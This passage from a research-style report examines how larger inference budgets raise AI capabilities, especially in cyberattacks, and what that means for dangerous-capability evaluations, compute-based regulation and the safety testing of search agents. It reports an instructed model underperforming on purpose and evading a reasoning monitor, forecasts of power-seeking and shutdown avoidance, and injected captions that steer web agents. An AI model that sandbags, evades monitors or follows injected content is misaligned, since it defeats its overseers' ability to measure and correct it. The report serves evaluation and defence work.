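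Wei, Stroebl and colleagues also tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with very little computation. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters and 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. With eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, the attacker could raise the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The options included more attempts, longer attempts, rewriting the prompt after each failure and retraining the model on its own successes. Because they included retraining, the result is only partly about computation at inference.

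For repeated attempts, they cite a formula from earlier work that can be written as

$$\text{pass@}k\approx e^{-a k^{-b}},$$

with *a* and *b* positive. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.3, one attempt succeeds 30% of the time. At least one of ten succeeds 55% of the time, one of 100 succeeds 74% of the time, and one of 1,000 succeeds 86% of the time. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. But an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, so every one of those successes is usable. An agent writing an essay or planning a laboratory experiment has no such check.

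### Biology and AI research

There is little comparable evidence in biology. *PhageBench* (2026) tests whether models can interpret the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Most models did better when they reasoned before answering, but some did worse. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, became less accurate at predicting which bacterium a virus infects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently better than standard ones at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. These were different models, so their training could explain some of the difference.

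Unlike AISI's result, neither of these is a curve over large budgets. I also can't assume that biology follows the same curve as hacking.

Tree search depends on a fast, reliable scorer. A program can check in seconds whether an agent has broken into a simulated network, but biological procedures have no such scorer because only a laboratory experiment can establish whether they work. Longer reasoning might still help someone plan.

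Automated AI research is a concern for a different reason, which is that other dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner if agents speed it up. The gains from very long runs have been modest in this area. For example, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' research agent improved little after its first 24 hours, even when its scores were reliable. AISI notes that results on ordinary software engineering from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggest the gains at high token budgets may not hold for every task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that gains are not guaranteed and depend on the task and on the method of search or checking.

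### Who can afford it

Well-funded groups can use the largest budgets first. Suppose two attackers use the same model, and one has 100 times the other's budget. With AISI's illustrative gain of 5.4 points per doubling, the richer attacker's success rate would be 36 points higher. If prices then fell by 90%, both would gain about 18 points, and the gap would remain until the richer attacker approached a 100% success rate.

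Prices have fallen about that fast. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference dropped by 90% in 18 months. At that rate, the $429 run on AISI's hardest range would cost $43 a year and a half later.

But many individuals can already afford $429. Money is a weak barrier to a single attack of this kind, and the need for access to a capable model without safeguards is probably a stronger one. Money matters more to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets or make thousands of attempts at one very hard target.

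Access also spreads because developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, bases its estimate on an index of cyber tests compiled by the research organization Epoch AI. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

### Spending on defense

Defenders can also pay for more computation, but it may help them less with some of their work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared 39 attack tasks, taken from hacking competitions, with 31 defense tasks, in which the agent had to answer questions about recorded intrusions by searching a company's logs. The agents worked in a single long attempt, without tree search. The table compares each model's score on a full budget of $2.10 per task with its score when any run that cost more than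 $0.80 counts as a failure.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defense, $0.80 | Defense, $2.10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack benefits more from extra computation than defense does. On attack tasks, an agent can use a larger budget to explore and recover from false starts. In a defensive investigation, it often spends the extra money on more searches after missing the important clue. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget again, to $4.20, raised its defense score by only 0.9 points.

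That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. GPT-5.5 gained more on defense than on attack, and Claude Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defense. The defense questions are also old and public, and both models earned at least half the points without access to the logs, so they may have seen the answers in training.

Besides investigating intrusions, a company can defend itself by using an attacking agent to find weaknesses in its own systems. It can copy those systems and reset the copy as often as it likes, so its agent can search where an outside attacker's might get only one try. The company still has to fix what the agent finds, and extra inference doesn't necessarily make that faster.

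### Rules based on training compute

Some AI laws use training computation as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as did a since-rescinded US executive order. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference scaling makes this measure less reliable.

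Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. Across the full range of the estimate, those four tenfold increases would match an increase in training compute of between 81 and 10,000 times, so the model could perform like one trained with anything from 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ operations. At the low end, it would match a model above the EU's threshold but below California's.

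A user could afford this for a few important tasks. If a query normally costs one cent, 10,000 times as much computation costs $100.

Adding inference to the total wouldn't solve the problem. At about two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to process 100 million tokens. It would take 500,000 such runs to reach 10²⁵ operations, yet some models took over AISI's simulated company network in a single run of that length.

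Ord thinks regulators should keep the thresholds, because models with the most training compute can use extra inference too and will probably remain the most capable. He suggests a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, or rules based on capability tests with large inference budgets. The EU's AI Office can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but SB 53 doesn't allow this. The code of practice that accompanies the EU law also requires developers to take inference compute into account.

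Ord also argues that inference scaling makes open weights somewhat less important. Someone who downloads or steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This limits large-scale use much more than it limits someone with one harmful goal. Ord accepts that the risk could increase for a few high-stakes tasks, because more of the available models could become capable enough to do them.

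### How far the argument goes

Returns to extra computation are roughly logarithmic, which limits how far anyone can raise a small model's performance. Ord acknowledges that current methods often reach a plateau that more computation cannot overcome, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardest range suggest that some tasks need a better model. Training compute therefore still helps predict what a model could do for most users on most tasks, though it is less useful for predicting what one determined user could do on one task.

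The model's provider can also see heavy use and act on it. A 15-hour attack involving 73 million tokens leaves a long record. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the company refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more context for those users. Such controls can matter more than the amount of computation. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at the attack tasks and scored 9.4%. The model scored 87.2% after the account had passed an OpenAI verification check, although other changes on OpenAI's side could have contributed.

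Extra computation is harder to detect when it is spread out. An attacker can divide the work among several accounts, or run an open-weight model on rented or private hardware. Ord points out that inference, unlike training, doesn't need one large data center, which makes it harder for governments to monitor and weakens rules that require computing providers to identify their customers. Long coding jobs also use many tokens, so high token use alone is a poor sign of misuse.

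Abilities that now require a lot of inference computation may later require less. A developer can use a model with a large amount of inference computation to produce good answers, then train a new model to give similar answers with less. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a lab do this successfully with language models, and he thought the process might stall quickly. The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps on AISI's company network, at the same 10 million tokens, shows that later models need less computation for the same work, but not that this kind of training was the cause.

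If developers do train these gains into later models, results that take a large inference budget today are an early warning of what later models will do in ordinary use. The training-compute thresholds would regain some of their value, because the inference used to produce training data counts toward the total. Open weights would become more important again, since anyone who downloaded the new model would get the improvement without running the search themselves. A company could also use such a model only internally. Ord notes that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a company places the model on the European market, so regulators might not know how capable it had become.

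## Measuring dangerous capabilities when the result depends on the budget

Suppose a safety team gives a model 100 hacking tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens each, and the model completes 20. The other 80 tasks may be too hard for it, or it may have run out of tokens on many of them. The team can find out by raising the limit and plotting how many tasks the model completes at each limit.

### Computing the curve

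A tester doesn't need a separate run for every point on the curve. One long attempt per task is enough if the tester records when it succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve for attempt *i* as

$$S_i(t)=\begin{cases}s_i & \text{if } t\ge\kappa_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *t* is the number of tokens used, $s_i$ is the attempt's best score (1 for success and 0 for failure on most tests), and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The capability curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all attempts. If three of four attempts succeed, at 1, 4 and 9 million tokens, the curve reaches 25%, 50% and 75% at those points. A tester who stopped at 5 million tokens would report 50%.

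If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound, because some of the unfinished attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the scaffold tested. The same model might do better with other tools or with tree search.

This way of computing the curve can mislead when the agent searches. $S_i(t)$ never falls, because one success counts at every larger budget, but a searching agent can find a good action and then abandon it. Testers should therefore also record which action the agent would choose if the search stopped at each budget. In the refund example, a single search of 200 simulations would show the agent choosing the form at 10, the supervisor at 100 and the login at 200. Reading several budgets from one search doesn't work for Sequential Halving, which plans its rounds around the total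 budget. The first 50 simulations of a 200-simulation search differ from a complete search of 50, so testers have to run each budget separately.

Testers also can't get a capability curve by comparing agents that happened to use different amounts of computation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs, even when the agent and the model were the same. But an agent may continue because its work is going well, so the correlation doesn't show that making the other agents continue would have raised their scores.

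### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers also used existing AISI results from two cyber benchmarks, one run on ten models and the other on five.

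| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond usual budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
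| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Separate hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones (company network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | – |

All the agents used a simple ReAct scaffold. Whenever an agent's history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the agent could continue. On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the software only acknowledged each answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and ended the attempt at the first fully correct answer. The cyber tests always included feedback on success.

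The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the one on FrontierMath was measured on only 12 tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks.

The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. Raising the TerminalBench budget from 7.3 to 10 million tokens increases it by only 37%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but for an increase from 1 to 10 million tokens. A reported gain from extra computation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting budget.

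The flat result on HealthBench is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks. An attempt ended early if a judge model found three or more consecutive answers equivalent. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended this way before using the full 10 million tokens. The models had stopped producing new answers, so the test can't show whether millions more tokens would have helped.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured whether each curve was still rising at its largest budget. They compared the score there with the score at half that budget:

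$$g=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

Here *y* is the score and *g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if *g* is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On a small benchmark, one lucky attempt can decide whether growth counts as weak. FrontierMath has 60 attempts per model in each feedback condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a *g* of 5.5.

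By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and all ten were still improving on the separate hacking tasks. On the network attack, three of the five models were still improving. The other two had flat curves, apparently for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled after a few steps, and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. AISI had found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

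Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that had more than one task. They solved tasks more consistently on five of the six, but used fewer tokens on only four. Much of the progress between generations therefore shows up as solving harder tasks with large budgets, which a test with a small budget would miss.

### Feedback and shorter attempts

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised the success rate on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Telling the model whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, extra submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

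This kind of feedback is realistic for hacking but not for laboratory work, so a score obtained with it would overstate how much a model could help in the lab.

The condition without feedback is also scored generously, because an attempt counts as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it.

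They also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that together had the same budget. The table gives the averages across models at the largest budget for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
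| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

Ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt on every benchmark, but their advantage was smaller for newer models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt on FrontierMath. A tester who always splits the budget the same way will therefore underestimate some models' capabilities.

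The large gain on HealthBench is probably inflated. An attempt counted as a success here if a judge model gave one of its answers more than 0.38 points. In a check against two stronger judges, that judge scored 17% of answers too high by more than 0.2, and about as many too low. The errors in the model's favor matter more, because only one of ten attempts has to score above 0.38. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, which would be true of an average but not of this measure. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the judge there accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

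None of these experiments used tree search. McFadyen and colleagues say they left out methods including adaptive branching and search guided by a scorer, and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. Tree search could matter most where models kept repeating the same answer, because some search agents reject duplicate candidates and have to try something else. It is unknown whether those other candidates would be better.

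### Time horizons that depend on the budget

AISI also summarizes cyber capability as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and then finds the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. A common way to do this is to fit the curve

$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln h)}},$$

where *p* is the model's success rate, *h* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are fitted numbers. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives

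$$h_{80}=e^{(a-\ln 4)/b}.$$

A larger token budget raises success rates and lengthens the time horizon. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the increase. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the estimate goes beyond the data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier found that without a token limit, recent models solved so many of the tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

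A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run increased with the time the task takes a human. The relationship follows a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rough examples rise considerably faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to billions for a week of work.

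The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every eight months at the small budget, it would double every five months at the large one. AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit in some tests to compare models over time, which is reasonable. But a government relying only on the trend at that limit would expect a dangerous capability to arrive later than it would for someone with a larger budget.

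### Testing an agent that searches

To find out what tree search adds, a tester should separately vary the budget, the breadth (how many candidates the agent considers at each node), the depth (how many steps it looks ahead) and the scorer. If several changed at once and the success rate rose, the tester might not know which change was responsible.

Some settings also have to be tested in combination. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshift, a measure astronomers use for distant objects. The score was *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A longer budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71 for agents without information about the task, probably because they pursued a wrong approach for longer, but it raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38 for agents with some information.

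The comparison also has to use equal computation. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that one system can cost nine times as much as another and discover almost the same things.

When agents are compared at equal computation, a tree search's total has to include rejected branches and every call to the scorer. McFadyen and colleagues leave their judge models out of the token counts. This is fair when a judge only grades the test, but a search's scorer is part of the agent. In Koh and colleagues' website agent, one search could make up to 400 scoring calls, and ignoring them would greatly understate the search's computation. Testers should also report how many actions the agent executed, since a real login page may lock after a few attempts.

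Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 tasks with a total of 10 million tokens per task. The results below are invented.

| How the agent uses the tokens | Tasks with at least one right result | Tasks where the chosen result is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| One long attempt | 40 | 40 |
| Ten short attempts, then a model chooses | 55 | 36 |
| Tree search with a model as scorer | 52 | 46 |
| Tree search with random scores, then a model chooses | 47 | 39 |

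Ten short attempts are the most likely to include a correct result, but tree search is the most likely to choose one as its final answer. For an attacker who can run every exploit and see which one works, the relevant score is the pass@10 result for ten short attempts, 55. For a user who can't check the results and must rely on the agent's choice, ten short attempts score 36 and tree search scores 46. The 55 and the 46 aren't comparable, because the first counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct and the second counts it only if the chosen answer is correct.

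The search with random scores is a control for the scorer. Both searches use the same model to make the final choice, so the difference between 46 and 39 comes from guiding the search with real scores. Without that guidance, branching does no better than one long attempt.

Tree search's lead of 46 tasks to 40 may be due to chance. Suppose tree search solved 13 tasks that the long attempt didn't, and the long attempt solved seven that tree search didn't. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 26% of the time. More tasks or repeated runs would help determine whether tree search is better.

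Next, the tester could keep the total at 10 million tokens and compare a wide, shallow tree with a narrow, deep one. Repeating the main comparisons at 2.5 and 40 million tokens would show whether the ranking depends on the budget, as it did for long and short attempts in the AISI study.

### Estimating expensive results from cheaper runs

Testing at very large budgets is expensive, so it would help to predict the results from tests at smaller budgets. AISI is working on this and describes it as an open question.

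The simplest way to estimate a model's performance at a large budget is to extend the curve from smaller ones. If a model solves 10% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 15% with 2 million and 20% with 4 million, it gains 5 percentage points each time the budget doubles. The same trend would give 30% at 16 million and about 43% at 100 million. The tester can check the prediction at 16 million before relying on the one at 100 million.

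But success can also come suddenly. No model in AISI's tests completed the whole attack on the company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who measured only complete attacks would have recorded zero at every budget below that, with no trend to extrapolate. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes gives earlier signs of progress.

A safer method is to run a random sample of the failed tasks for longer. The team at the start of this section had 80 failures at 2 million tokens. Suppose it reruns 20 of them with 50 million tokens each, and the model solves eight. That suggests the model would solve about 32 of the 80, for a total of 52 tasks instead of 20. With such a small sample, the total could plausibly be from 38 to 69, but even 38 is almost twice the original score. Rerunning the sample uses at most a quarter of the tokens that rerunning all 80 would.

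A safety team's own spending limit doesn't have to match what it assumes an attacker can spend. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) similarly separates a company's budget for comparing coding agents from its cap on running the one it chooses. A team with little money can still test a few tasks at the attacker's full budget.

### When to stop

AISI and Irregular suggest tracking how the cost per success changes with the token limit. At a very low limit, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit lets more attempts finish, and the cost per success falls. If the limit keeps rising, most of the extra money eventually goes to attempts that have already made a mistake they can't recover from, and the cost per success rises again.

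In this invented example, a tester makes 100 attempts at $1 per million tokens, and each attempt stops when it succeeds.

| Token limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 5 million | 12 | $474 | $40 |
| 20 million | 30 | $1,632 | $54 |
| 50 million | 36 | $3,642 | $101 |

AISI recommends finding the point where the cost per success is lowest. That point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost someone with many targets, but a poor place to stop a test of maximum capability. In the example, stopping there would give a success rate of 12%, a third of the rate at 50 million tokens. Each of the last six successes costs an extra $335, which an attacker with one valuable target might be willing to pay.

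A better rule for measuring maximum capability is to keep raising the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks, which is the rule behind what AISI calls minimum informative budgets. The highest setting isn't always the best, though. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased, but gained nothing from the last step up to the maximum. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, that model did best at running a simulated vending business at high rather than maximum effort.

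A curve can also flatten because the model refuses to help. On 60 biology questions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. More tokens wouldn't close that gap, so testers often use a version of the model trained not to refuse.

A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also instructed it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own. But if a model did underperform on its own, its capability curve could level off well below its real ability.

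### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers the most advanced models. It requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, and lists test-time compute and scaffolding among the things to adjust. Evaluation teams must also have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

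The code requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, and to test it in the way they expect others to use it. It doesn't set a token budget. Expected use includes scaffolds that developers know people already use with similar models, unless they can rule out similar use of their own model. If tree search agents become common, developers would therefore struggle to justify testing only single-pass agents.

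One of the code's exemptions lets a developer skip independent external testing if its model is "similarly safe" to an older one, judged partly by scores on lightweight benchmarks. Newer models often gain more from extra computation, so two models could score the same on these benchmarks but very differently on tests with a large budget. The code also requires that the developer know of no difference in capability that could materially raise the risk, but a developer that never tested at a large budget might not know of one that exists.

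The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

### What companies do and disclose

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines capability levels that require stronger safeguards. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. The definition doesn't specify a budget, although a model that can do either for $100 is much more dangerous than one that needs $10 million.

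During Astra's development, OpenAI judged from preliminary tests that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its protections, and later concluded that Astra had reached that level. Acting before the tests are conclusive makes sense when scores are lower bounds.

The GPT-6 Astra system card acknowledges that longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability than the tests did. This doesn't weaken the cybersecurity finding, because a lower bound is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold. The limitation matters more for biology, where OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level because it missed the threshold on all four current tests. That conclusion may well be right, but capability curves that had levelled off below the thresholds would support it better than single scores.

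Companies also differ in how they use extra attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about models released in 2025:

- Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and success in at least one of five attempts on some virology questions.
- OpenAI reported success in at least one of 12 attempts on cyber tasks for GPT-5.
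- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For research tasks in machine learning, it reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours.

Each of the two sets of Google DeepMind runs totals about 32 hours, so they come close to comparing short and long attempts at equal total time. The comparison of developers found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba).

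Published reports of benchmark scores often omit the details needed to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the seven benchmarks, including research papers, company announcements and leaderboards. Of these sources, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, and 56% gave no number of attempts per task. For TerminalBench, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave a limit of 1 million tokens per task and at least five attempts. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no token limit or number of attempts.

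The Astra system card reports that Astra's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, combines five attempts at each flaw. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so a larger budget couldn't have raised the score. Anthropic also reports ExploitBench results for Claude Mythos 5.1, but a fair comparison would require giving both models the same number of attempts and the same budget.

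### Does maximal elicitation overstate the risk?

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. A reasonable objection is that few attackers will reach that limit. Most don't have a simulation they can reset, a program that checks each answer, or an expert team to build a scaffold. They may not have the same model either. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra, for example, came from a restricted-access version with more cyber capability than ordinary users get.

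Overestimating the risk also does some harm. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. If a test greatly overstates what attackers can do, defenders may lose access to a useful tool for little benefit.

This is a good argument against reporting only the highest score, but a weaker one against running the test, because the same capability curve also gives the score at a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high-budget end of the curve shows what well-funded groups could achieve, and the low-budget end shows what almost anyone could. Testers can also report results with and without feedback, and with a simple scaffold as well as the best one available.

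Choosing a realistic budget is harder, because an attacker can do more with the same money over time. Once someone publishes a good scaffold, other people can use it without the skill to build it. If prices also keep falling as fast as they have, a run that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 in a year and a half. A tester who considers $100 a realistic budget for an attacker should test at $1,000 as well, especially if the developer plans to release the weights, since it can't take them back when prices drop.

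## Testing the behaviour of an agent that searches

To measure how often an agent misbehaves, rather than what it can do at its best, a tester has to run it the way people will use it. If the agent searches, that means testing the whole system: the model, the proposer's settings, the scorer, the search rule, any safety filter and the budget.

### What a change can invalidate

A change in any of these parts can invalidate an earlier test result. In the refund example, either doubling the budget or giving permission slightly less weight moved the saved login into first place. A developer might make either change as routine tuning, without thinking of the result as a new system that needs its own safety tests.

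Developers can't repeat every test after every change, but the method that Wu and colleagues used to study attacks on web agents helps them decide which tests to repeat. Wu and colleagues represent the agent as a graph of components and measure how often each component's output could lead to the attacker's goal. In their worked example, a model that captions images passes on the attacker's message 80% of the time. The model that proposes actions follows such captions half the time, so 40% of its proposals serve the attacker. If the developer then replaces the scorer, both measurements still hold because the captions and proposals come before scoring, so only the scorer's effect and the final rate need new tests.

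This shortcut works for a search that looks one step ahead, like the one they attacked. In a deeper tree, scores determine which situations the proposer receives next, so a new scorer can change the proposals too.

### What 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose a team runs a single-pass agent 300 times and sees no bad action. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of a bad action, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* runs with no bad action, the 95% upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

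Now suppose the same model is the proposer in a search that draws 100 independent candidates. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being bad, the rare-action formula implies that 63% of searches contain at least one bad candidate. Whether the agent carries it out depends on the scorer. If a bad candidate gets the top score in 2% of the searches that contain one, the agent chooses a bad action in 1.3% of all searches. If it gets the top score in 90% of them, that figure rises to 57%, and the 300 clean runs are equally consistent with either result.

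To show that fewer than 1% of searches contain a bad candidate, the team would need to show that the rate per draw is below about 1 in 10,000, which takes roughly 30,000 clean single-pass runs. Running the searching agent 300 times instead also takes 30,000 draws, plus the scoring, but it tests the scorer and the filter too. If the agent never chooses a bad action in those runs, the team can put an upper limit of about 1% on how often the complete system chooses one.

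The calculation assumes that the tasks are varied enough. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the bad action is possible in only one task in 100, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 tasks allows it. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice a bad action. AISI treats its own counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of bad actions and flags none in 300 runs, the results are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

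### Forecasting from smaller samples

A clean run can still contain information about how close the model came to a bad action. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to produce. For each prompt, it estimates the probability of a bad response, called the elicitation probability, instead of recording whether one response was bad. This probability plays the same role as *p* above.

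The riskiest prompt among 100,000 will usually be worse than the riskiest among 1,000. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that

$$-\ln Q(n)=k\,n^{-c},$$

where *k* and *c* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 reaches 0.1%, and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. The left side has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 4.6%, and one in 100,000 will reach 13%.

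The forecasts were useful but not precise. Jones and colleagues tested them on prompts that asked Claude models for dangerous chemical or biological information, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a safety team, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical fit.

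Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. When no instructions in the small test had made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. They caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

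A team testing a searching agent could estimate elicitation probabilities from the candidates that the search already generates. On a task with an elicitation probability of 4.6%, a search with 100 draws would almost certainly include a bad candidate. But the method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Search can break that assumption, because high scores lead the agent into situations that a single-pass agent would rarely reach, and reflections on failed branches change the prompt. The team would therefore have to sample from real searches at the intended budget.

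### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI gets realistic prompts from its own users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take anonymized ChatGPT conversations, remove an older model's reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count the bad replies to forecast how the new model will behave after release. Once it is released, the same graders check its real conversations to measure how accurate the forecast was.

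The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of bad behavior. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

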